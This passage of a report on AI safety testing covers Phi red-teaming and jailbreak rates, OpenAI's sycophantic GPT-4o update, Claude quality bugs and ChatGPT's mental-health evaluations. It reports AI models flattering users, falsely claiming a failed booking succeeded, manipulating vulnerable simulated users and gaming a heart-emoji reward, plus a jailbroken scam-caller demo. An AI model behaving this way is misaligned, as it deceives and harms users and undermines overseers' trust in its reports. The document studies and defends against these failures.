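Microsoft next applied the method to Phi-3.5, which supports more languages. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested it in Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and English and report that its safety behaviour carried over "surprisingly well", although the safety training had been only in English. Haider and colleagues, however, report that Phi-3.5-mini refused 88% of malicious prompts in German but only 69% in Chinese and 60% in Japanese, with about 2,800 prompts per language. Mistral-Nemo, a model from another developer, also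 refused fewer in Chinese and Japanese than in German, so the prompts or the grader, which was again GPT-4, may partly explain the gap.

The red team tested Phi-4 for two weeks, and the developers addressed the risky behaviours it found in further rounds of training. According to *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024), the model output protected content in 12.1% of tests and jailbreaks succeeded in 7.3%, both well below the Phi-3 figures. Harmful continuations rose to 3.6%, from at most 1.0% for the original Phi-3 models.

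Microsoft used GPT-4 to grade Phi-3's answers and GPT-4o to grade Phi-4's. The harm scores for Gemma, Llama-3 and the first Mistral model are identical in the two reports, which suggests that Microsoft did not regrade the older answers. Some of the apparent difference between Phi-3 and Phi-4 may therefore come from the change in grader.

Microsoft has kept the method since then. *Phi-4-Mini Technical Report* (2025) describes an "almost identical" approach, with safety results on par with those of Phi-3.5-mini. According to DIGIT, a technology news site, Microsoft counted 67 red-team operations in 2024, including tests of every new Phi release.

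Microsoft's more recent publications focus more on whole products. Its revised internal standard has separate requirements for models, platform services and applications, as Lagonsin (2026) reports in *Microsoft expands AI oversight in 2026 transparency report*. Microsoft says it red-teamed Browse with Copilot, a feature that carries out tasks on the web, with realistic attacks and added protections before launching a preview that collected feedback.

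### Lessons from more than 100 products

The Phi models were a small part of the red team's work. By October 2024, the team had completed more than 80 operations on over 100 products, 24% of which were bare models, according to SC Media's *Microsoft shares insights from red teaming 100 GenAI products*. Bullwinkel and colleagues drew on this work in their January 2025 paper.

Microsoft's team uses software for the tasks that gain most from volume, such as writing variations of a prompt, running known attacks and scoring simple cases like explicit sexual content. Running many tests also helps the team measure how often a failure occurs. People choose which risks to test, design attacks that combine several parts of a product, and define new kinds of harm. The team also relies on specialists in fields such as medicine and cybersecurity, where it finds automated graders less reliable. It considers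 human testers essential for judging how a reply would affect someone in distress, or how people from another culture would understand it.

Red teaming differs from benchmarking in that testers search for new kinds of harm, although benchmarks make models easier to compare. In one operation, the red team investigated whether a model could persuade people to fall for a scam. The testers connected a jailbroken model to speech software and built a working demonstration of an automated scam caller. The demonstration established that the danger existed, but it didn't measure how often the model would help a scammer or how many people would be deceived. Such findings can later become benchmarks, which other teams at Microsoft run.

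In one case, the testers scanned the services behind an AI application that processed videos and found an outdated version of FFmpeg, a widely used video-processing program. This version had a known flaw that let an outsider trick the server into sending requests for them. The testers uploaded a malicious video file as an ordinary user might, then checked the server's replies for details of internal systems that outsiders should not be able to reach. An attacker could have used the flaw to gain further privileges inside the system.

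The red team only finds weaknesses, so the product's engineers made the repair. They updated FFmpeg and moved it to an isolated environment with no network access. The update removed the known flaw, and the isolation limits the damage if someone finds another. Safety training for the model would not have helped, because the weakness was in FFmpeg. Bullwinkel and colleagues do not report a later test of the repair.

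They also argue that this work will never be complete. Theoretical research suggests that if a model has any chance of producing a certain output, a long enough prompt will elicit it. Training can make such prompts harder to find but cannot rule them out. Fixes can also create new weaknesses, and social norms about acceptable output change. The researchers therefore borrow a goal from computer security, which is to make an attack cost more than the attacker would gain. They consider most models still cheap to jailbreak and recommend repeated break-fix cycles as one way to raise the cost.

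### From fewer harmful answers to a safer product

The Phi-3 results are good evidence that the trained models gave fewer harmful answers to the red team's prompts. Whether users were also safer depends on how closely those prompts resemble real use, and there are several reasons to expect a smaller benefit than the results suggest.

The developers wrote some of their training data in response to the red team's findings, then measured progress on prompts from the same team. Haider and colleagues do not say whether they kept the prompts used for measurement separate from those that had shaped the training. If the two sets overlapped, part of the 75% reduction shows only that the models had learned to handle known examples.

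The reduction in harmful answers that users receive also depends on how many of the real failures the red team found. Suppose the failures it found account for 40% of the harmful answers users would receive. If training removes three quarters of those answers and no others, users would receive 30% fewer harmful answers. The reduction could be larger if training also prevented failures that nobody had found, but testing with prompts chosen by the red team cannot show whether it did.

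In all four main Phi-3 scenarios, the user was trying to obtain harmful content, unlike the mother in the pharmacy example. Bullwinkel and colleagues think harmful content is probably worse when a user like her receives it by accident than when someone seeks it out, and they observe that most safety research overlooks these accidental cases. The red team did include average users as well as adversarial ones in its Phi-4 exercise.

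Haider and colleagues advise companies that build on Phi-3 to add filters, test the model for their own purpose and train it further where needed. But Stanford HAI, a research institute, has warned that customising a model can weaken its safety training even when nobody intends it. Microsoft (2026) has since found that even very little additional training can shift a model's behaviour across many categories of harm. A company therefore has to repeat the safety tests on its customised version.

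Microsoft can monitor and update the models in its own services after release, but because Phi-3's weights are open, people can also download copies that Microsoft can neither monitor nor withdraw. A safer version helps only the people who install it, and anyone who wants to exploit the older model's weaknesses can keep using that model indefinitely.

Another company that hosts a copy can run its own loop on its users' conversations, but Microsoft learns of the failures only if that company reports them. Monitoring is harder when the model runs offline, as it did when Abdin and colleagues compressed Phi-3-mini to about 1.8 gigabytes and ran it on an iPhone 14. Even the app's maker then sees no conversations unless the app stores them and sends them back later.

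## Two updates that passed their tests: GPT-4o and Claude in 2025

OpenAI can follow how people use ChatGPT, unlike Microsoft with its downloadable Phi-3 models. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in April 2025. That month the company nevertheless released an update that made ChatGPT flatter its users, and withdrew it within days. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, spent part of the following summer looking for faults that its own tests had missed. Most of what outsiders know comes from the accounts both companies later published of what had gone wrong.

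### The GPT-4o update, day by day

The update was a new version of GPT-4o, which OpenAI had added to ChatGPT in May 2024 and revised several times since. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that each update combines many small training changes that staff first test separately.

OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and completed it on Friday. Staff spent the weekend monitoring early use and internal signals, including user feedback. The new version praised users too much, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday, staff had concluded that they did not want this behaviour. Late that night they changed the system prompt to reduce the harm quickly. The system prompt is the set of standing instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday they began a full rollback to the previous version,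 which took about 24 hours because they wanted to keep the service stable and avoid causing new faults.

The rollback limited the damage, but the March version it restored also had problems with sycophancy, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*.

### How user ratings became a reward

OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to give answers that score highly on several reward signals. These signals measure things like whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The relative weight of each signal affects how the trained model behaves.

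The April update added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI says this signal is often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. The company says the changes in the update together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

An invented example shows how this can happen without anyone intending it. A user asks about a weak business plan. A frank answer scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.3 on the user-rating signal, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If user ratings have a weight *w*, the total reward is

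(1 − *w*) × primary score + *w* × user-rating score

The frank answer scores higher when *w* is 0.2 (0.70 to 0.66), but the flattering answer scores higher when *w* is 0.4 (0.72 to 0.60). The higher-scoring answer switches at 0.25, so a modest change in weight can reverse what the model learns. OpenAI's accounts do not include the real scores or weights.

The update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data. OpenAI believes that each change, including the use of ratings, may have contributed to the sycophancy, although each had looked beneficial when tested separately. The company had seen memory worsen sycophancy in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect. In its first account, OpenAI also blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. It described thumbs ratings there as a normal part of how it shapes its models, so it is unclear how new their use was.

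### What each check found

| Check | What it covered | Result before launch |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Mathematics, coding, chat, personality, general usefulness | Generally good |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly harm by malicious users, plus high-stakes questions about topics such as suicide | Good enough to proceed |
| A/B test | Thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage among a small number of users | Users liked the new version |
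| Expert testers | How the model behaved in hands-on conversations | Some found it slightly "off" |
| Sycophancy test | Not part of the release process | None |

The good results were weaker evidence than they appeared. The A/B test measured users' approval, which the training had also rewarded, so a version that had learned to flatter users would do well in both. The offline evaluations did not specifically measure sycophancy, so only the expert testers could have noticed it.

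OpenAI says it weighed their subjective doubts against the other results and launched because the users who had tried the model liked it. Four employees told the New York Times that users preferred the answers of the new version, which staff called HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone then tried HH and said it felt off, according to the newspaper's report, reprinted in Khaleej Times as *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*.

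The accounts differ on how specific this warning was. OpenAI says its testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy and that some were more concerned about tone and style. According to The Decoder's summary of the newspaper report, the team found HH too sycophantic, and management approved it anyway to prioritise engagement. If so, OpenAI overruled a specific warning, which is a more serious failure than misjudging a vague one. Neither account is conclusive, because the newspaper relied on employees' recollections and OpenAI was explaining its own mistake.

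In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, a blog post about OpenAI's account, Willison (2025) considers the company's biggest mistake to be trusting automated evaluations and A/B tests over its testers. But testers' impressions can also be wrong, and a company that acted on every doubt would release very little. OpenAI could instead have turned the testers' vague doubt into a specific test. It already had thousands or more conversations from the A/B test, and grading a sample of them for sycophancy would have shown whether the testers were right.

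### New rules and later releases

In its account of 2 May, OpenAI announced several changes to its release process. Problems such as hallucination, deception, unreliability and an unsuitable personality can now block a launch, as other safety problems can. The company committed to blocking launches on the basis of indirect measurements or testers' judgement, even when A/B test results look good. It also said it would add sycophancy tests, let volunteers try some versions early, and announce even small updates along with their known limitations.

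GPT-5, released in August 2025, offers some evidence that OpenAI followed through. *GPT-5s Are Alive* quotes sycophancy results from the model's system card, the safety report that OpenAI publishes with a major release. On a fixed set of prompts, the sycophancy score fell from 0.145 for the most recent GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's main chat model. OpenAI also measured sycophancy in conversations from early A/B tests, the kind of check that the April update lacked, and found that its prevalence fell by 69% among free users and 75% among paying ones.

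OpenAI made both measurements itself, and its grader may have been more accurate on one model's answers than on the other's. The results also don't show whether OpenAI would follow its most demanding new rule, because the new version scored better and the company had no reason to block its launch.

OpenAI continued to publish tests for smaller updates. Its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* compares the default ChatGPT model of 15 August with a new version launched on 3 October, and introduces a test for emotional reliance on the chatbot. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* describes the powerful bonds that some people had formed with OpenAI's models, so a company that makes its chatbot less flattering may receive complaints even if the new version is better for its users.

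### Experiments on training with user feedback

OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. A direct test would be to train the same update with and without the user-rating signal and compare how sycophantic the two versions are, but OpenAI's account includes no such comparison. Experiments elsewhere test parts of the explanation.

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on good and bad ratings from users simulated by other language models. The conversations covered four settings: therapy-like conversations, travel bookings, advice about risky actions and political questions. After each round, the researchers trained the model on the ratings and used the new version in the next round. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds, although the original model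 had received safety training.

In the booking setting, the tool returned an error that the user could not see. Users tended to give bad ratings when the model admitted the failure, so the model learned to claim it had made the booking. The researchers then had GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations from the training data. The model stopped lying about bookings but learned to talk users out of travelling, which the filter was less likely to catch.

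In a further experiment with the therapy-like conversations, only 2% of the simulated users gave good ratings when the model encouraged harmful habits such as drug use. The model learned to recognise these users from details about their character and encouraged their habits, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. Its scores on public tests of sycophancy and toxicity did not differ from the original model's. Adding general safety data to the training sometimes improved such scores but did not remove the harmful behaviour.

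These results show that training on ratings can produce manipulation that ordinary tests miss. The researchers designed the simulated users to reward manipulation, so the results can't be used to estimate how often real people would reward it.

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a Meta experiment with real users. The researchers built a reward model that predicts whether a user will give an answer a heart emoji, which users of the Meta AI chatbot do for about one message in 1,000. They then trained three versions of a Llama 3 model that differed only in the weight on this reward. The weights on the helpfulness and safety rewards stayed at 0.7 and 0.3. Users were assigned to the versions at random, and each version answered at least a million prompts.

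| Weight on hearts | Hearts from users | Helpfulness score | Answers containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Baseline | Baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Users often give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so the model learned to end conversations. When hearts were given the highest weight, it sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to a user who was typing gibberish. Its tone also became more cheerful, and its safety score fell slightly. The reward model was poor at telling true answers from false ones and sometimes marked down justified refusals.

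An A/B test that counted only hearts would have favoured the version with the largest loss of helpfulness. This supports OpenAI's explanation in one important respect, because even a small reward based on users' approval changed the model's personality and improved its live results. But Han and colleagues did not measure sycophancy, which is a different fault from cheerfulness. Meta's later *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) concludes that models of user ratings are unsuitable as a direct training target, partly because people tend to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where flattery is common.

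Studies differ on how strongly people prefer AI that agrees with them. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports a clear preference for AI that validates users unconditionally. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, found a weaker and less consistent pattern in three datasets of human choices between answers. In votes from Chatbot Arena, the preferred answer was more agreeable than the rejected one in 28.4% of cases and less agreeable in 19.8%. Some of this preference is harmless, because a good answer agrees with a user who is right.

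The gap in Chatbot Arena rose to 23.4 points when users made invalid claims about morals or relationships. For the same kind of claim, the gap was −2.3 points in Community Alignment, a dataset from annotators in five countries, who slightly preferred the less agreeable answers. Chatbot Arena's voters are ordinary users rating answers for themselves, so they more closely resemble the people who press ChatGPT's thumbs buttons. OpenAI also said it had underestimated how many people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice.

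Bhattacharjee and colleagues did not train a model on these choices, so they did not measure how much sycophancy such a preference would produce. The resulting sycophancy could be stronger than the preference. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) cites formal work showing that training against a learned reward can amplify biases in the data used to learn that reward.

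The same researchers at Meta tested how adding a one-paragraph user profile before a question designed to invite undue agreement changed models' answers. Undue agreement rose in all 14 models, by an average of 7 percentage points. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. The profiles were synthetic, and their effect was smaller when a long conversation separated them from the question. Still, the result makes OpenAI's suspicion about memory more plausible.

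Other evidence suggests that most sycophancy does not begin with user ratings. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested three small open models at each stage of their training with three sycophancy benchmarks. Before preference training, the models' sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of what they were afterward. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. In one model, OLMo 3, the largest rise in agreement with users' opinions came later, during reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.

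This does not contradict OpenAI's explanation, which concerns why one version was more sycophantic than the previous one. A model can acquire a general tendency to agree early in training, and a new reward can then strengthen it. None of the three models learned from live user ratings, and the OLMo result is a reason for caution because sycophancy can also increase late in training without such ratings. The experiments make OpenAI's explanation plausible but do not show how much of the April change came from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down data.

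### Three faults in Claude

Flattery tends to improve a chatbot's ratings, so ratings are a poor way to detect it. By contrast, users complained about the faults that affected Claude in August and September 2025. Those faults reduced the quality of Claude's answers and code, but nothing in Anthropic's account suggests that they made it less safe.

In early August, users began to report poor answers from Claude. I Like Kill Nerds' *Anthropic finally admits the Claude quality degradation, weeks too late* (2025), a developer's blog post, lists bad edits, lost context and contradictions in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traces the problems to three bugs in the systems that run its models.

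The first bug sent some requests for the Sonnet 4 model to servers configured for much longer conversations. It began on 5 August and at first affected 0.8% of the model's requests. A routine change to how Anthropic distributes traffic made the problem much worse on 29 August, and it affected 16% of requests in the worst hour, on 31 August. A user whose request had gone to the wrong server was likely to be sent there again, so some people had repeated problems while others had none.

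A wrong setting on 25 August caused the second bug. It occasionally gave a high probability to words or characters that did not belong, so a user who wrote in English might see Thai or Chinese characters in the reply.

The third bug affected how the software chose each next word. A language model gives every possible word a probability and picks from the most likely ones, which Anthropic found with a fast, approximate method. In late August, its engineers removed an older workaround because they believed they had fixed the problem it was written for. The workaround had also been hiding a flaw in the approximate method, which sometimes returned completely wrong results. The flaw appeared only under certain unrelated conditions, such as which operations had run just before, so the same prompt could work once and fail the next time.

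Anthropic had tested its changes with benchmarks, safety evaluations and spot checks, and released them to small groups first. It says its evaluations missed the damage partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, and that it relied too heavily on noisy tests. Noise can hide a fault of this size. On a test of 1,000 tasks, a bug that affects 0.8% of them can lower the score by at most 0.8 percentage points. If the model normally passes 80% of the tasks, the score has a standard error of about 1.3 points from chance alone.

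The same bug can still affect many users. Someone who sends 45 requests, each with a 0.8% chance of going to the wrong server, has about a 30% chance of having at least one misrouted. Anthropic found that roughly 30% of active Claude Code users had at least one misrouted message during the period. The calculation is only an illustration, because the real rate changed over time and the requests were not independent.

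Complaints were hard to interpret because the three bugs had different symptoms and affected different models and platforms. When negative reports rose sharply on 29 August, Anthropic did not immediately connect them with that day's traffic change. It deployed a fix for the first bug on 4 September, 30 days after the bug began. OpenAI noticed its problem within days, but its update had reached users all at once and changed the whole chatbot's behaviour.

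Privacy rules also slowed the investigation. Anthropic limits how and when engineers can read conversations, especially those users have not submitted as feedback. These limits protect users, but they kept engineers from seeing many of the exchanges they needed to identify or reproduce the bugs.

Anthropic responded with evaluations that better distinguish working systems from broken ones, and said it would run quality tests continuously on the systems that serve users. It added a check for unexpected characters and replaced its approximate method of choosing words with an exact one. It also promised better tools for investigating user feedback without weakening privacy, and asked people to keep sending reports.

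### Claude Code in spring 2026

Similar complaints about quality returned the following year. Fortune (2026) reported that several users had cancelled their subscriptions and that a senior AI executive at AMD had called Claude Code "unusable for complex engineering tasks." In April, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the decline in quality to three changes in its products.

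The first was a deliberate trade-off. On 4 March, Anthropic reduced the default amount of reasoning that Claude Code did before answering, because long delays could make the program appear frozen. In its tests, the lower setting gave slightly worse results and much shorter waits on most tasks. Anthropic misjudged how much users would mind the worse results, and it restored the old setting on 7 April after they objected.

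The second change, on 26 March, was meant to save time when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. Claude Code was supposed to delete the model's older reasoning once. Because of a bug, it deleted reasoning again at every later step, so Claude no longer had a record of why it had made earlier decisions. The bug passed human and automated code reviews, several kinds of software test and internal use. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle, and two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce. Anthropic fixed it on 10 April.

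The third change was an instruction to keep answers short, which Anthropic added on 16 April after several weeks of internal testing. Its usual evaluations had found no decline. During the investigation, engineers removed lines of the instructions one at a time and ran a wider set of tests. One of these tests showed a 3% drop, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction on 20 April.

The continuous testing that Anthropic promised in 2025 might not have caught these problems. All three changes affected products built around the model, and developers who used the model directly through Anthropic's API were unaffected. Tests run through the API could therefore have passed while Claude Code was getting worse.

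Anthropic has promised to run a broad set of evaluations for every change to Claude Code's instructions. For changes that might make the model less capable, it will add longer trial periods and gradual rollouts. More of its staff will use the same version as the public, because some of the problems were hidden in internal builds. The company says that users who sent feedback or posted reproducible examples made the repairs possible.

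### Finding failures without reading conversations

Users report only some failures, and privacy rules prevent engineers from freely reading conversations to find the rest. Anthropic's Clio, described in 2024, partly solves this problem. A language model summarises each conversation, leaving out identifying details. Software then groups similar summaries, and a model writes a description of each group. The system discards groups with too few users, so analysts can study patterns without reading individual conversations.

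This approach can reveal problems that nobody thought to test for. If many users suddenly start complaining that Claude forgets earlier instructions, a new group may appear or an existing one may grow. Analysts could check whether the complaints began after a particular update. They could also use technical records that contain no conversation text to compare complaints across servers and software versions. In August 2025, such a comparison might have linked the misrouted requests to poor answers sooner.

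Clustering works less well when the summaries don't reveal the failure. In the pharmacy example, the summary might show only that a parent asked about fever syrup and received a dose. Flattery is also hard to spot, since "the assistant encouraged the user's business plan" could describe either good advice or sycophancy. The company could instruct the summarising model to look for undue agreement, but that model would need the same checks as any other grader.

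Rare failures are even harder to detect, because the rule that protects privacy by removing small groups of conversations can also remove the first few cases of a serious problem. A group's size doesn't measure the failure rate, since the group may include harmless conversations and miss failures that look different.

Engineers also need exact details to repair a fault. A summary would not preserve the prompt, settings and sequence of steps that triggered the idle-session bug in Claude Code, so they need a conversation that a user has chosen to share or an artificial one that reproduces the failure. Clustering can help them decide which cases to look for. A small sample from users who have agreed to human review can show how often the failure occurs among those users, but the rate may not apply to everyone because people who agree may differ from those who refuse.

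## ChatGPT and users in distress

Replies to people in a mental health crisis are hard to test because such conversations are rare and specialists often disagree about what a good reply looks like. In October 2025, six months after withdrawing the flattering GPT-4o update, OpenAI published *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations*, which describes how it improved these replies. It covers three areas: psychosis, mania and similar severe symptoms; suicide and self-harm; and emotional reliance on the chatbot. OpenAI had released the improved version of GPT-5, then ChatGPT's default model, to users on 3 October.

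### Five steps and the clinicians' part in them

OpenAI's staff first define the problem by mapping the kinds of harm that could occur. They then start to measure it with tests, data from real conversations and research with users. Next, outside experts in mental health and safety review the definitions and policies. Staff then reduce the risk by training the model further and changing the product. Finally, they measure again and repeat the work where necessary.

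More than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care practitioners took part, from a pool of nearly 300 clinicians. OpenAI lists their tasks without saying which step each belongs to, but most are easy to match. Clinicians advised on the overall approach and confirmed the choice of problems to work on, which fits the first and third steps. They helped produce the test sets used for measurement. They also wrote ideal responses to prompts about mental health, which can serve as training examples for the fourth step. For the last step, psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 responses from the new model and earlier ones. Some clinicians may have done only one of these tasks, so not all of them necessarily approved the result.

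OpenAI put the definitions into its taxonomies. The mental health taxonomy covers psychosis and mania, as well as milder signs such as isolated delusions. OpenAI left out acute depression because its work on suicide already dealt with the most dangerous cases. The emotional reliance taxonomy distinguishes healthy use from an exclusive attachment that harms a user's relationships, well-being or obligations.

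In one of OpenAI's examples of how it wants ChatGPT to respond, a frightened user believes that aircraft are stealing their thoughts. ChatGPT takes the fear seriously but says that no outside force can do this, offers exercises to calm the panic, and suggests talking to a professional or a trusted friend.

OpenAI also changed the product around the model by giving users access to more crisis hotlines, adding reminders to take breaks, and sending sensitive conversations that started with other models to safer ones. Any improvement in real use may therefore come partly from these changes, not only from the new training.

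### How common these conversations are

OpenAI estimates that 0.07% of users active in a given week show possible signs of psychosis or mania. It also estimates that 0.15% have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.15% show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. In *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*, The Decoder calculates that, with about 800 million weekly users, this is roughly 560,000 people in the first group and 1.2 million in each of the others. Some people belong to more than one group, so adding the numbers would count them more than once.

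The shares of messages are smaller, at 0.01%, 0.05% and 0.03%. For suicide, the share of users includes only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the share of messages also includes implicit signs of suicidal thoughts.

All six figures depend on an automated system that allows some false alarms to find more real cases. OpenAI warns that small differences in method can change the figures considerably. It does not say whether it corrected them for the system's errors, which can have a large effect when events are this rare. The figures also describe what people write and are not diagnoses. A novelist's draft could be mistaken for a crisis, and someone who hides their symptoms would not be counted.

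### Three kinds of result

OpenAI measured the improvement in production traffic, on an automated test and through clinicians' ratings.

| Area | Fall in non-compliant responses in production | Compliant responses on the automated test, August to October | Fall in undesired responses, rated by clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar | 65% | 27% to 92% | 39% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 65% | 77% to 91% | 52% |
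| Emotional reliance | About 80% | 50% to 97% | 42% |

The columns have different baselines. The production figures and the automated test compare the October model with its predecessor, the 15 August version of GPT-5, while the clinicians compared it with GPT-4o. Suppose GPT-4o gave undesired responses in 50% of cases, the August model in 40% and the October model in 30%. The October model would then give 40% fewer undesired responses than GPT-4o but only 25% fewer than the August model. OpenAI did not publish clinicians' ratings of the August model, so the clinicians' results cannot directly confirm the other two columns.

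The automated test contains more than 1,000 conversations for each area, chosen because they were likely to produce bad responses. The August model's 27% score therefore does not mean that it failed 73% of users with signs of psychosis. If, for example, only 5% of such conversations in real use are as hard as those on the test, and the model fails 73% of these and 1% of the rest, its overall failure rate is 4.6%. If the new model fails 8% of the hard conversations and still 1% of the rest, its overall rate is 1.35%. Failures would then have fallen by 89% on the test but by 71% in real use.

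Hard tests are useful because they measure progress on cases that would rarely appear in a random sample. But OpenAI built its new tests around cases its existing models handled badly, which puts those models at a disadvantage. A new model with just as many weaknesses, but different ones, would probably score higher.

The production figures are closer to what users experience, but OpenAI gives them only as percentage reductions. A 65% reduction could be from 10% to 3.5% or from 1% to 0.35%, and the number of people still receiving bad responses would differ tenfold. OpenAI also doesn't explain how it graded the production responses, and its figure for psychosis and mania covers only "challenging" conversations.

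These results all measure whether ChatGPT's replies matched a written standard or a clinician's judgement. OpenAI does not report following up with users to learn whether they sought help, recovered or came to harm.

### What clinicians' disagreement means for a grader

Clinicians who scored the same responses agreed on whether they were desirable in 71% to 77% of cases. OpenAI calls this fair reliability, but some agreement would occur by chance. If two clinicians each marked a random 20% of responses as undesired, they would still agree 68% of the time. Corrected for chance, 74% agreement would then be 0.19 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If each marked half the responses as undesired, it would be 0.48. OpenAI does not publish the share of responses that clinicians marked as undesired, so outsiders cannot make this correction.

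The disagreement also limits how closely any grader can match the clinicians. Suppose every response has a correct label, and each clinician independently finds it with the same probability. Agreement of 71% to 77% then implies that each clinician is right about 82% to 87% of the time, so a perfect grader would match a single clinician's labels at that same rate. A grader that matched them 95% of the time would be reproducing some of that clinician's mistakes or personal preferences. In practice, some responses have no single correct label, because clinicians hold different professional views.

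Random errors in the labels can also hide part of a real improvement. If clinicians mislabel 15% of responses in both directions, a true fall in undesired responses from 40% to 20% appears as a fall from 43% to 29%, a reduction of 33% instead of 50%. This may partly explain why the clinicians' results show a smaller improvement than OpenAI's production figures. Ratings can also exaggerate an improvement if reviewers expect a new model to be better, and OpenAI does not say whether the clinicians knew which model had written each response.

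An automated test does not show this uncertainty, because its grader applies one reading of the taxonomy to every response, and that reading may be too lenient. *VERA-MH Concept Paper* (2025) describes a public test of how chatbots respond to suicide risk. In an early trial, its automated grader rated chatbot behaviour as best practice 88% of the time, while clinicians did so 46% of the time. Clinicians rated 7% as actively damaging, a rating the grader never used. The clinicians agreed with one another in only 36% to 48% of ratings, depending on the question.

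More precise criteria can help raters agree. In *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026), researchers and specialists in psychosis wrote criteria, and human raters who applied them reached almost perfect agreement. Such criteria make a grader easier to check, but people who agree on a narrow question can still disagree about whether the whole reply was good.

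Agreement can also be high mostly because the decisions are easy. For *SAFE-Teen* (2026), a test of chatbots in conversations with simulated teenagers, ten clinicians reviewed 30 conversations, with three reviewers for each. The grader, Claude Sonnet 5.5, matched the majority in 91% of the 612 judgements where at least two clinicians agreed. Most of these judgements concerned whether a criterion applied. On the 58 judgements where the criterion did apply, chance-corrected agreement was 0.66.

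### From a new category to a release test

Before October 2025, OpenAI's standard safety tests covered suicide and self-harm but not emotional reliance or other mental health emergencies. The company added both categories to the tests it runs on future models. It also ran the new tests on the August model, which was already in use, to get a baseline.

In the accompanying system card addendum, OpenAI lists the new categories alongside older ones such as hate, extremism and sexual content. A language model grades each response, and the score is the share of responses that follow OpenAI's rules on disallowed content. OpenAI calls these tests "Production Benchmarks", although they consist of deliberately hard cases.

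Scores rose less on the older self-harm tests than on the new ones. They went from 87.4% to 93.3% on prompts about self-harm intent, and from 80.5% to 89.0% on requests for instructions. The August model had much more room to improve on the new categories, for which OpenAI had no release tests when the model launched.

Running the full set of tests also shows whether a fix has made something else worse. The score for extremism fell from 93.3% to 92.5%, and the share of wrong answers on a test of factual questions rose from 49% to 52%. These changes are small and OpenAI does not attribute them to the mental health work, but a test of distress alone would not have shown them.

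OpenAI uses the new categories as regression tests for later updates, but it does not publish a minimum score that a model must reach before release. It also expects to change its taxonomies and methods, so future scores may not be comparable with those from October.

### Risk that appears over several conversations

A request that looks harmless by itself can look dangerous if it follows an earlier conversation about suicide. In May 2026, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT could carry some of this context forward. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", short factual notes that a specially trained model writes about earlier signs of serious risk. ChatGPT keeps them for a limited time and uses them only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern. Psychiatrists and psychologists advised on when to create a summary,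 how much earlier context to include and how long it should affect replies.

OpenAI tested GPT-5.5 Instant, the default model at the time, on cases in which the risk became clear only across several conversations. Safe responses improved by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others. In separate tests of long single conversations, the company's wider updates improved safe responses by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others.

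OpenAI does not give the scores before and after, or say whether the gains are relative or in percentage points. A relative gain of 50% means the earlier score was at most 67%, and a gain of 50 points means it was at most 50%. Either way, ChatGPT had previously failed at least a third of the long suicide and self-harm conversations on the test. These were again difficult cases, so the failure rate in ordinary use was probably much lower.

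The summaries create a new kind of error, because a false summary could affect ChatGPT's behaviour in later conversations. In more than 4,000 evaluations, the summaries scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety and 4.34 for factual accuracy. OpenAI does not say who or what gave these scores. When OpenAI compared ordinary chats with and without the summaries, it found no meaningful difference in users' preferences.

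That same month, OpenAI let adults name a friend or relative whom it may alert if they appear to be at serious risk of self-harm. According to FutureFive's *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Trusted Contact for adults* (2026), software detects a possible emergency and a trained person reviews it before any alert goes out, ideally within an hour. The contact receives no transcript. When OpenAI first announced its plans, Futurism's *OpenAI Says It Will Let Users Add Trusted Contacts* criticised the company for not stating what would trigger an alert. It also pointed out that people must already know about the risk to opt in, but OpenAI did not warn new users that heavy use could affect their mental health.

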